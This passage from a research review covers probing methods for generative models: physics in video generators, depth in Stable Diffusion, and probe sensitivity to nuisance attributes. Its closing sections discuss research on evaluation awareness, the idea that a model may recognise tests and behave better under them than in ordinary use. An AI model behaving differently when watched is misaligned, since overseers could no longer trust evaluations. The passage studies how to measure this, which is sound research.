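The latent is clean when $\alpha_t$ is 1 and pure noise when it is 0. At $\alpha_t = 0.01$, the latent has shrunk to a tenth of its size and the noise is at almost full strength. One pass of the noisy latent through the network gives activations at every layer. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, and it matches how diffusion models train. But the model might have generated a different video if it had started from that noise.

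Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, instead ran the sampler backwards. Their models generate a video by following a velocity $v$, which gives the direction and speed of change at each point on the way from noise to latent. A forward step of size $\Delta t$ is

$$Z_{k+1} = Z_k + \Delta t\, v(Z_k, t_k)$$

To undo it exactly, one would need the velocity at $Z_k$, which is the unknown. The researchers used the velocity at the known point instead:

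$$Z_k \approx Z_{k+1} - \Delta t\, v(Z_{k+1}, t_{k+1})$$

If the velocity always equals the current value, a forward step of size 0.1 takes 1 to 1.1, and the approximate backward step takes 1.1 to 0.99 instead of back to 1. Halving the step size cuts this error to a quarter but requires twice as many steps, so the total error roughly halves.

A probe for physical plausibility was right 82% of the time when the noise was recovered in 100 steps but only 57% of the time with 20 steps, even though the noise from 20 steps still reproduced the original video with only mild loss of quality. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical signal depends on following the model's own path closely. This can't hold for every physical concept, because Kneifl and colleagues read speed and gravity accurately from videos with random noise added.

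### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

In 2023, Chen and colleagues probed a version of Stable Diffusion trained on images without depth information. They used it to generate 1,000 pictures and removed those that were corrupted, explicit or without depth, such as comic art, which left 617. Two other networks labelled the finished pictures, one by outlining the main object and the other by estimating the relative depth of each pixel. These labels are estimates, so the probes could at best learn to match the two networks' output.

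Like the object probes, the depth probes did far better on the trained network than on one with random weights. Their error was 0.47 at the last denoising step, compared with 0.95 for the best probe on random weights.

Both concepts appeared early. Probes could detect the object's rough outline at the second of 15 steps, when the decoded picture still looked like noise, and they improved little after the fifth. The network that had supplied the depth labels did not produce usable depth estimates from the partly denoised pictures until step 11. That comparison is a little unfair because the network was built for clean images. A better comparison is with probes trained on the VAE's own activations, which show how much a linear probe can extract from the latent without the diffusion model.

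| Step | Activations | Overlap with the object's outline (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 5 | VAE | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 15 | Diffusion model | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 15 | VAE | 0.71 | 0.84 |

By the last step, much of the object's outline was readable from the VAE, but depth still was not.

To test whether the model used these representations, Chen and colleagues tried to move objects. They shifted an object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, in a picture 512 pixels wide. Then, with the probe fixed, they used the gradient of its error to adjust the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They did this during the first five steps, then let the model finish the picture with the same prompt and starting noise.

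Across 1,855 attempts, the new object's median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original object. Shifting the depth map in the same way reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63. The comparison was with an untouched picture rather than one given an equally large random change. But a random change is unlikely to move an object to a place chosen in advance, so this is good evidence that the model uses the outline. Extending the changes beyond the first five steps had almost no further effect, so the layout is probably settled by then.

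### Breaking a concept into words

Depth has a value at every pixel, but "painter" and "affection" do not. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, studied such concepts with a method called Conceptor, which expresses one word of a prompt as a mixture of others. It doesn't fit a probe to activations. It looks for a weighted sum of word embeddings,

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

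that can replace the original word in the prompt.

For each concept, the researchers collected 100 pictures. They trained a small network to assign a weight to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Stable Diffusion's vocabulary, so that the weighted mixture of tokens helped the model remove noise from those pictures. They kept the 50 tokens with the largest weights. To explain a single picture, they removed these tokens one at a time, regenerated the picture from the same noise, and kept only the tokens whose removal clearly changed it.

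One image of a snake was decomposed into "gecko" and "twisted", and one of a camel into "giraffe" and "cashmere", apparently because of the texture of the camel's coat. Removing "Monet" from a picture of a painter made the painting disappear. The concept "president" consisted largely of individual presidents, which resembles the exemplar theory of concepts. Reducing the weight of "stork" in "crane" changed the shape of the construction crane, so both meanings of the word had influenced the same object.

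Pictures generated from these mixtures resembled the originals more closely than those from six other methods. But each mixture is only one set of words that can produce such pictures, and another set might work as well. Removing "gecko" shows what the word contributes to the mixture, but the prompt "snake" contains no embedding for "gecko", so the experiment does not establish that the model uses the concept of a gecko when it generates a snake.

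### Notes, chords and tempo

Chen and colleagues had to estimate their labels, but researchers who synthesise their examples know the labels exactly and can control which features occur together. In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) synthesised examples of seven concepts: tempo, time signature, notes, intervals, scales, chords and chord progressions. In recorded music, these concepts are correlated with one another and with the choice of instruments. In the synthetic dataset, 92 instruments play the same notes and chords, so a probe cannot identify a chord from the instrument playing it.

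One study probed Jukebox and MusicGen, which generate music much as a language model generates text. One network converts sound into a sequence of discrete tokens, and a transformer predicts each next token. A recording can therefore go straight into the model without added noise. The study used four-second clips and, for Jukebox, averaged the activations over time. For tempo, it trained the probe on the middle 70% of speeds between 50 and 210 beats per minute and tested it on the slowest and fastest, so the probe had to extrapolate.

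Wei and colleagues found that both models represent these concepts, to a degree that varies with layer and model size. The probes on the transformers were small neural networks with 512 hidden units, so they may have computed some of the concepts themselves.

Interpreting the study's results also requires its input baselines, which are probes on standard descriptions of the sound itself. One such description, the chromagram, measures how much energy the sound has at each of the twelve pitch classes, from C to B. This nearly identifies the note being played, so a probe's success at naming notes from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model has learned about notes. Chord progressions are a better test because they depend on the order of several chords.

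### Speed and gravity in video generators

Kneifl and colleagues used a physics simulator to make 200 short videos of each of three scenes: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown through the air under gravity of varying strength. They ran the videos through three openly available video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, giving each model the first frame, an empty prompt and the noisy latent.

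The probes were ridge regressions, which predict a number from a weighted sum and penalise large weights. The researchers scored them by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the models' input, meaning the noisy latent and the first frame. The table gives scores with signal and noise equally strong, averaged over layers, and in brackets the margin over the input.

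| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rolling ball | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
| Total momentum of the colliding balls | 0.74 (+0.24) | 0.76 (+0.54) | 0.58 (−0.01) |
| Gravity on the thrown ball | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (+0.69) | 0.92 (+0.58) | 0.83 (+0.65) |

As the noise decreased, probes could predict the rolling ball's speed from the input almost as well as from the activations. But for gravity and launch angle, probes on the activations scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher than probes on the input in every model, even at the lowest noise level.

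These probes averaged only the tokens in a small disc around the ball, which made up 1 to 2% of the total. Averaging all the tokens worked much worse for gravity, with scores of 0.13 to 0.23. Probes could also read speed and gravity from the tokens for a single moment, although working out either one requires several frames. For gravity, probes on these tokens scored 0.41 to 0.81 in the activations and at most 0.12 in the clean latent. Attention must therefore have moved information from other frames into the tokens at the ball's position.

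Probes also predicted each ball's speed after the collision from tokens before it, scoring 51 to 80% as high as they did with later tokens. The model processes all the frames together, so attention can copy information from later frames to earlier ones, and the result doesn't necessarily show that the model forecasts the speed.

At the highest noise level, where the noise had 10,000 times the power of the video, probes on the input performed at chance, but probes on the activations already recovered the rolling ball's speed and direction accurately. Some of this accuracy may come from the disc, which follows the ball's true position as recorded by the simulator. If activations contain information about where a token lies in the frame, their average over the disc can be used to infer the ball's path. Kneifl and colleagues tested this with a disc that mirrored the ball's motion. Activations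 from that disc contained some information about direction, though much less than those from the ball's own tokens. The test used a moderate noise level, so it does not show how much the disc contributed at the highest one.

They next tested the probes on changed scenes, with a new floor, a can instead of a ball, a different camera angle, or five balls instead of two. Without adjustment, the probes had a median $R^2$ of only 0.16, but their predictions had a median correlation of 0.90 with the true values. For example, if the true speeds are 2, 4 and 6 and a probe predicts 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect, but $R^2$ is $1 - 14/8 = -0.75$. Using ten videos from the new scene to correct the scale and offset raised the median $R^2$ to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only to 0.30 for Open-Sora, even though its probes had done well on the original scenes.

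Finally, they tried to reverse the direction of a rolling ball. They took 52 starting noises from which each model generated a ball rolling left, and pushed the activations toward the probe's direction for rolling right during the first quarter of denoising.

| Balls that rolled right | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push toward "right" | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt asking for "right", no push | 30% | 2% | 4% |
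| Push toward "left" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The direction clearly affects the motion, but the push could also disrupt it. After a push toward "left", which should have changed nothing, the tracking software could still classify only 77%, 50% and 33% of the balls as rolling left. The steering probe differed from those in the first table in having a separate vector for each token. Probes that averaged over tokens failed to steer, and a stronger push ruined the video before the ball turned. There is therefore no comparable evidence that the models use the speed, momentum or gravity that probes can read from them.

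### Possible and impossible events

Esmati and colleagues asked more broadly whether a probe can tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. Their two main benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel, pair ordinary scenes with versions in which, for example, an object vanishes behind a screen or passes through another object. They used reverse sampling to run these videos through three generators, LTX-Video and small versions of Wan and CogVideoX. Then they averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe on each layer.

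The probes on Wan judged single videos correctly 81.27% of the time at the halfway noise level, averaged over layers and both benchmarks. Probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L reached 71.36%. V-JEPA 2 is a non-generative model that learns by predicting the representation of hidden parts of a video, and researchers had expected this kind of training to encourage knowledge of physics. Probes on the VAE latents scored 50%, the same as guessing, so Esmati and colleagues concluded that the diffusion models construct the signal themselves.

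The diffusion models had no such lead on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, where generators and other video networks all scored between roughly 55% and 68%. On simple simulated throws, probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity with an $R^2$ of at least 0.88.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the main result. It compares LTX-Video with V-JEPA and with VideoMAE, which learns by filling in hidden pixels. V-JEPA did best on only one of the two benchmarks, and the ranking depends on the probe, although Kneifl and colleagues summarise the study as finding V-JEPA best. Punzo and colleagues trained both linear probes on averaged activations and attentive probes, which use attention to combine individual tokens across space and time.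 The table gives the best layer for the largest version of each model.

| Model | Minimal Video Pairs, linear | Minimal Video Pairs, attentive | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 64.7% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 91.9% | 31.4% | 73.9% |
| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 83.0% | 49.7% | 48.4% |

The linear probes score lower here than in the study by Esmati and colleagues, partly because the scoring is stricter. On Minimal Video Pairs, the probe must classify both videos of a pair correctly. On IntPhys 2, it must rank both possible videos in a scene above both impossible ones, which a random ranking achieves one time in six.

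LTX-Video does at least as well as V-JEPA on both benchmarks when the probes are linear, as they were in Esmati and colleagues' study. More than half of the Minimal Video Pairs in this test also came from InfLevel. The disagreement between the two studies is therefore less about the models than about which kind of probe to use. Attentive probes recover more information from V-JEPA and VideoMAE, but they can also compute relations between frames that the models never represented explicitly. The studies also differ in other ways, since Punzo and colleagues used only 16 frames per video and versions of LTX-Video distilled by its developers. IntPhys 2 has only 51 test scenes, so small gaps in its scores are weak evidence of a real difference between models.

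Punzo and colleagues also shuffled the frames of each video, which reduced every attentive probe's score on Minimal Video Pairs by at least 13 percentage points. On IntPhys 2, however, the score for one version of V-JEPA did not change, so its probe was probably using cues that do not depend on the order of events.

### Comparing a probe with the model's own estimate

Esmati and colleagues describe their models as knowing "more than they show". In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Saeed Ghorbani (2026) looked for the same gap between knowledge and output in models that turn a sentence into six seconds of human movement. These models output the positions of the body's joints, so anyone can calculate the physics of a movement exactly.

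At each denoising step, a diffusion model's output also gives an estimate of the finished result. The network computes this estimate $\hat x_0$ from its activations $a$ and its noisy input $x_t$. For any property $y$ of the finished movement, such as balance, it follows that

$$I(y;\hat x_0) \le I(y;a,x_t)$$

Pimentel and colleagues applied this inequality to sentences. In principle, a good enough probe on the activations and noisy input should do at least as well as any readout of the estimate. If it does better, the reason may only be that the activations hold the information in a more convenient form. To claim that the activations hold information missing from the estimate, a researcher has to show that they add information beyond the best available readout of the estimate.

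Ghorbani tested this on the motion generator MDM. The test for balance used 3,000 movements, and the test for the rate at which bodies fall used 2,940 movements from prompts about jumping. The table gives $R^2$ for predictions of the finished movement made a fifth of the way through denoising. The tuned readouts were linear probes or small neural networks, whichever did better on validation prompts.

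| Readout | Balance | Fall rate of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated directly from the estimate | 0.784 | 0.152 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 0.850 | 0.374 |
| Tuned readout of the layer | 0.863 | 0.427 |
| Tuned readout of the estimate | 0.889 | 0.351 |
| Tuned readout of both | 0.889 | 0.428 |

The first two rows suggest hidden knowledge in both cases, but the sign of it for balance disappears once the estimate gets an equally careful readout. Adding the layer then gives no improvement. To test whether the method could detect a very small gain for balance, Ghorbani added an artificial signal worth 0.005 in $R^2$ to the activations, and the method detected it.

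The fall rate is the exception, with the layer adding 0.077. For part of denoising, the activations therefore contain information about how fast a jump will fall that no tested readout could get from the estimate. The gain drops to about 0.04 at 40% of denoising and below 0.02 by 60%. It must reach zero by the end, because the estimate then determines the finished movement. In a second model, MotionDiffuse, the gain was only 0.025, and one of two repeat fits showed no gain.

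The same reasoning applies to the input. When Esmati and colleagues run a labelled video backwards through a model, the activations depend only on the clean latent and the prompt, so they can't contain more information about plausibility than those two. Their probe's 50% score on the latent must reflect what that probe could extract from it.

A linear probe could miss the information. Suppose the brightness of one region over four frames is 1, 1, 0, 0 because an object leaves, or 1, 0, 1, 0 because it vanishes, reappears and vanishes again. Both sequences average 0.5, and in both the changes between frames add up to −1. The absolute values of the changes add up to 1 in the first sequence and 3 in the second, but a linear probe cannot take absolute values. Giving each frame its own weight helps only if the vanishing happens at similar times in different videos.

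Ghorbani rebuilt the baseline with the latents of IntPhys videos. Every readout that was linear in the latent correctly told the possible version of a scene from the impossible one in only 50 to 55% of pairs. A linear probe on the size of the change between frames, in each cell of a coarse grid, reached 78%. The latent therefore already contained information about plausibility. The diffusion model may still make that information much easier to use, since Ghorbani's best readout judged single videos correctly only 62% of the time.

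The same qualification applies to the gravity result of Kneifl and colleagues. Gravity can be calculated from the ball's position over time, but the input probe averaged the latent over the ball's tokens, which discards most of the information about position. The large margin over the input probe is good evidence that the model turned the ball's path into a directly readable value for gravity, but the input may already have contained all the information needed to calculate it.

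### Why the generated physics can still be wrong

Video generators often produce motion that breaks physical laws, even though probes can read speed and gravity from their activations. One reason is that the probes tested an easier task than generation. Kneifl and colleagues fed the models simulated videos in which a ball already moved correctly, and a model can represent this motion without being able to generate correct motion from pure noise. Reverse sampling follows the model's generation process more closely, but it also starts from a finished video.

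Kneifl and colleagues point out that the probes also read physical states, not the laws that connect them. In a collision, a model could represent each ball's momentum before and after the impact but have nothing that keeps the total constant. Each reading would then be accurate for the generated video, even though the video violated conservation of momentum.

Training does not require a video generator to get physics right. The model learns to remove noise from its training videos, which presumably include cartoons and special effects. Representing impossible events can help it do this, so it may distinguish them from possible events and still generate them. According to Esmati and colleagues, earlier tests found that larger video generators still failed at basic mechanics outside the range of their training data and imitated the nearest training example.

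The readable information may also appear too late in the network to guide the motion. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of Wan at a time during generation, then used their probes to score the finished videos. Damage to the early layers, especially around the fourth, reduced plausibility most, but plausibility was most readable at layer 22 of 30. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because damage to an early layer affects every later one, whatever the early layer represents. Kneifl and colleagues cite a September 2026 study, *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, which traced failures to attention heads that set the motion early in generation.

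In the motion generators Ghorbani studied, the most common error was a body floating above the ground. When MDM's own estimate showed floating a fifth of the way through denoising, the finished movement floated 80% of the time. A probe that correctly predicted floating was therefore detecting accurate information about a physically wrong movement. Stopping such samples early saved less than a tenth of the computation, partly because the failures were concentrated in a few prompts. When the prompt was a person walking on a balance beam, MDM generated the walker without the beam, and nearly every sample floated.

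## Controlled tests of whether probes separate concepts

The score $T + 0.4N$ showed that a probe can rank restaurant reviews perfectly by their opinion of the service and still depend on their opinion of the food. Ordinary test sets can't reveal whether real probes do this, because the concept and the nuisance attribute usually occur together in them, as they did in the training data. Researchers therefore control the nuisance by generating sentences with a chosen correlation between two concepts, editing texts so that only the nuisance changes, or rewording a prompt while keeping the task the same.

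### Sentences with known concepts

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates English sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, a sentence about a brilliant scientist who celebrates remarkable findings is labelled active, present, positive and science. They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and ran them through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

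The four concepts varied independently unless the researchers correlated them. To correlate science with positive sentiment, they sampled positive sentences about science more often. The concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a sentiment probe that had learned to detect science would do badly on the test.

They trained a logistic regression probe for each value of each concept, such as "past" or "negative". For comparison, they used sparse autoencoders, which learn without concept labels to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. Their main measure was the mean correlation coefficient. For each concept $z_j$, they found the feature $\hat f_j$ that correlated most strongly with it on the training sentences, then measured that correlation on the test sentences and averaged over the $n$ concepts:

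$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho(\hat f_j, z_j)$$

For probes, the probe's score replaces the feature. A value of 1 means that each concept has a feature that tracks it perfectly, apart from scale.

When the concepts were uncorrelated in the training data, each probe was nearly perfect on its own concept and at chance on the others. The probes scored well above the autoencoders until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9, although the probes' scores were steady only up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the past tense and the passive voice, the probes' scores dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. One kind of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, started with a lower score but kept roughly the same score at every correlation.

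### One concept in many features

The autoencoders' low scores could mean that each feature mixes several concepts, or that each concept is split among several features. Two further measures distinguish these cases. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of feature $i$'s predictive importance that goes to concept $j$. With four concepts, the feature's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_4 P_{ij}$$

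A feature that helps predict only sentiment has a disentanglement of 1, and one that helps equally with all four concepts has 0. Completeness uses the same formula for each concept, but with each feature's share of the concept's importance, and with the number of features as the base of the logarithm. If only two of four features help predict sentiment, and they help equally and predict no other concept, both have a disentanglement of 1, but sentiment has a completeness of 0.5.

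The autoencoders had high disentanglement, meaning most features tracked one concept, but low completeness, meaning no single feature captured a concept fully. When Mueller and colleagues limited the number of features a classifier could use, it usually stopped improving after about ten. With the simplest kind of autoencoder, it was still improving between ten and fifty. A probe can use every entry of an activation at once, which probably explains much of its lead.

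High disentanglement suggests that changing a feature should affect only its own concept. To test this, the researchers took the best feature for each concept value and set it to five times its highest training value. They then used probes on the last layer to measure how much every concept changed. They defined selectivity as the change in the target divided by the total change in all values of the other concepts.

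Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training data. Changing a sentiment feature can also affect eight unrelated values (two voices, two tenses and four domains). At a selectivity of 0.25, each of these changes by half as much as the target on average, and at 0.84 by about 15% as much. Changing a feature that responds to only one concept can therefore still affect several.

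Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, so interference between features does not explain their lack of selectivity. Effects can add up perfectly even when neither feature is selective. For example, if one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and science by 1, and another raises them by 1 and 2, changing both features raises sentiment and science by 3 each.

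These interventions used autoencoder features, so they don't show whether intervening along a probe's direction would be more selective. This grammar is also simpler than real text, with four concepts, a limited vocabulary and clear labels for every sentence, so probes that separate concepts here may not do so in real text.

### Edits that change only the nuisance

Klein tested probes on ordinary text by editing it. In restaurant reviews, the target was the opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. Two more tests used Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance was negation, such as "not" and "never", in one test and first-person words, such as "I" and "my", in the other.

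Klein trained probes on samples in which the nuisance agreed with the target 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. For the biographies, 90% is close to the natural rate, since 85% of the surgeons in the dataset are men and 91% of the nurses are women. Each test used 70 standard probes, fitted in ten ways at each of seven layers. The fitting methods included mean differences and logistic regressions with penalties of different strengths.

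People had edited the restaurant reviews by rewriting one opinion and leaving the other alone. For the biographies, a language model swapped first names, pronouns and gendered nouns. For the Amazon reviews, it proposed small changes, such as replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models then compared each pair of texts without being told which one was the edit or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept only the pairs that both models accepted.

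The measure of nuisance sensitivity is

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in score when an edit flips the nuisance}}{\text{average gap in score between the two target classes}}$$

The change counts as positive if it goes in the direction that the training data linked with the nuisance. Suppose reviews score 10 on average when the service is good and 0 when it is bad. If changing only the food from bad to good raises the score by 6, the sensitivity is 0.6. For the score $T + 0.4N$, the sensitivity is 0.4.

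The table covers probes trained with 90% agreement whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | Nuisance sensitivity, Qwen2.5-7B | Nuisance sensitivity, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
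| Negative sentiment, first person | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Negative sentiment, negation | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

In Qwen, changing the opinion of the food moved each of these service scores more than halfway to the other class. The occupation probe most sensitive to gender was more than four times as sensitive as the least, although their AUROCs were nearly the same. As a check, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap.

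Probes with higher AUROC were not reliably less sensitive. Among probes of similar accuracy, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the tests. Checking that a probe responds to its target doesn't identify the less sensitive probes either. The most accurate service probes all responded fully to edits of the service, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

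The probes' training data seem to have caused most of this dependence. The first person is about equally common in negative and positive Amazon reviews (66% and 68%), while negation is more than twice as common in negative ones (64% and 30%). Yet when the nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of training examples, typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Probes should have been more sensitive to negation if they picked up a nuisance because of its natural link with the target.

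Training on data in which the nuisance and the target were independent removed most of the effect. In the biographies and Amazon reviews, average sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of zero. In the restaurant reviews, it still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 in Qwen, partly because the directions for food and service had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so moving an activation along the food direction also moves it along the service direction. Balanced training data keep food from biasing the estimate of the service direction, but they don't make the two directions perpendicular.

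Changes in opposite directions also cancelled out in the average. With balanced training, an edit to the food typically moved a service score by 0.25 of the gap in one direction or the other, but the typical net shift was only 0.07. A probe like this could be adequate for comparing large groups of reviews but unreliable for judging a single one.

### Sensitivity that a correlation can hide

Klein's results seem to conflict with those of Mueller and colleagues, whose probes held steady up to a correlation of 0.5. Klein's most accurate service probes in Qwen still had a sensitivity to food of 0.15 to 0.54 when the two attributes agreed 70% of the time, which for balanced yes-or-no attributes is a correlation of only 0.4.

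The two measures differ in how strongly they react to a nuisance. If $T$ and $N$ are independent and vary equally, the correlation between $T + \alpha N$ and $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

The correlation with the target is 0.88 for a sensitivity $\alpha$ of 0.54, and 0.99 for a sensitivity of 0.15. A probe can therefore be quite sensitive to a nuisance while still correlating strongly with the target. Mueller and colleagues suggest that, with a suitable method, researchers may not need to worry about correlated concepts unless the correlation is nearly complete. That may be reasonable for locating a concept, but a probe whose score is meant to measure a concept needs a stricter standard.

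### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Klein also proposed a way to choose among equally accurate probes, which requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. The researcher compares the probes only on examples where the target and the nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food, or the reverse. The score $T + 0.4N$ ranks these correctly, giving 1 to the first kind and 0.4 to the second. But the gap is only 0.6, compared with 1 for a probe that ignores food, so this probe makes more mistakes when the activations are noisy.

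The table shows the nuisance sensitivity of the chosen probe in Qwen after training with 90% agreement. In the last column, the chosen probe could also be one that Klein fitted after removing the nuisance's mean difference from the activations.

| Target and nuisance | Highest overall AUROC | Highest AUROC where the two disagree | The same, with nuisance removal allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
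| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negative sentiment, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negative sentiment, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In these four tests, the rule lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average, or 0.007 with nuisance removal. These figures may overstate the loss, because Klein measured AUROC on data where food and service agreed 90% of the time, so a probe could score higher by relying on food. The service probe remains a problem, since food still shifts its score by a third of the gap.

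The restaurant result rests on few examples because both judges accepted only 41% of the 210 edits, and the judges often disagreed. Two other language models later rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as broken text or as having changed the opinion or a fact. The probes ranked much the same whichever edits Klein included, so these errors affect the size of the shifts more than the comparison between probes. The method also covers only nuisances that a researcher has thought of. For example, a service probe that passes the test for food could still depend on the length of the review.

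### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Some concepts are present only in how a prompt describes a situation. One is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so researchers have looked for signs of it in activations. They usually take the difference between the mean activations for prompts that announce an evaluation and for prompts that describe ordinary use, then score how well this direction separates other prompts of the two kinds. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that the score rose with model size, while Manek reported in 2026 that it fell.

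Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested whether the wording of the prompts could explain the disagreement. Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, which makes 36 pairs of framings. Both framings in a pair introduced exactly the same tasks, so nothing else differed between the two groups of activations. Each direction then had to separate 400 other prompts, labelled as tests or ordinary use. The score was the best separation at any layer:

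$$\max_{\ell}\,\left|\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\right|$$

Because of the absolute value, a direction that ranks the prompts backwards gets the same credit as one that ranks them correctly.

The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. These pairs share the same description of an evaluation, a trial in which an oversight team watches the conversation, and differ only in their description of ordinary use.

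| Ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A request sent by an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models appear to recognise tests better with the agent framing but worse with the private chat, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which framing they chose. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, and both published results fell within the range of these correlations.

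Chance can easily distort a correlation across four models, so Noël refitted the trend for each pair on separate halves of the 400 test prompts. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.87, after a correction for using half the data. The trend therefore depends mostly on the framing rather than on the choice of test prompts. In six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, the correlations again ranged from clearly negative to almost +1.

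The directions also differed between pairs of framings. Two directions from the same pair, computed on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of about 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees. The near-perfect agreement within a pair is to be expected, because the same tasks follow both framings. Their effects mostly cancel in the mean difference, which leaves the effect of the framing text. A single task gave almost the same direction as the whole set. When Noël used Manek's prompts, which varied more in wording, a single item recovered very little of the full direction.

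### Why more test items do not help

Suppose model A scores 0.20 and model B scores 0.18 when averaged over many framings, but under one framing A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.21. Adding test items under that framing would make the estimates of 0.15 and 0.21 more precise, so the wrong ranking would look more certain. Averaging over more framings would bring the scores closer to 0.20 and 0.18.

Noël used generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement, to put numbers on this. It splits the variation in scores into parts. Let $V_{\text{model}}$ be the variance from lasting differences between models, $V_{\text{framing}}$ the variance from each model's particular response to each framing, $V_{\text{item}}$ the same for test items, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ whatever remains. With $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

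$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{framing}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{item}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}}$$

Lasting differences between the four Qwen2.5 models made up only 0.8% of the total variance. The variance from models' responses to framings was 13.4 times that from their responses to items. With one framing and one block of items, reliability was 0.018, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because adding items does not reduce the term $V_{\text{framing}}/k$. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, even with a fixed set of items.

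By convention, comparing models requires a reliability of about 0.80. Noël estimates that reaching this would take about nine framings if the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. The published scores for these four models span 0.102, but their averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. If the true differences are that small, no number of framings would be enough with these items. These estimates are rough because they come from only four models. The corresponding reliability was also low in the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 models, and it ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across all the sets.

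Choices that papers often leave out also affect results. Noël wrote twelve versions of the procedure that all fit one published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens they included. In an analysis that included version as a factor, it accounted for 27.5% of the variation, more than any other single source.

### Looking like a test

The 400 test prompts were also flawed, because their labels could be predicted from their format. Prompts labelled as tests were artificial multiple-choice questions, and the rest were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choices". Almost any direction that responds to prompt format would therefore score well.

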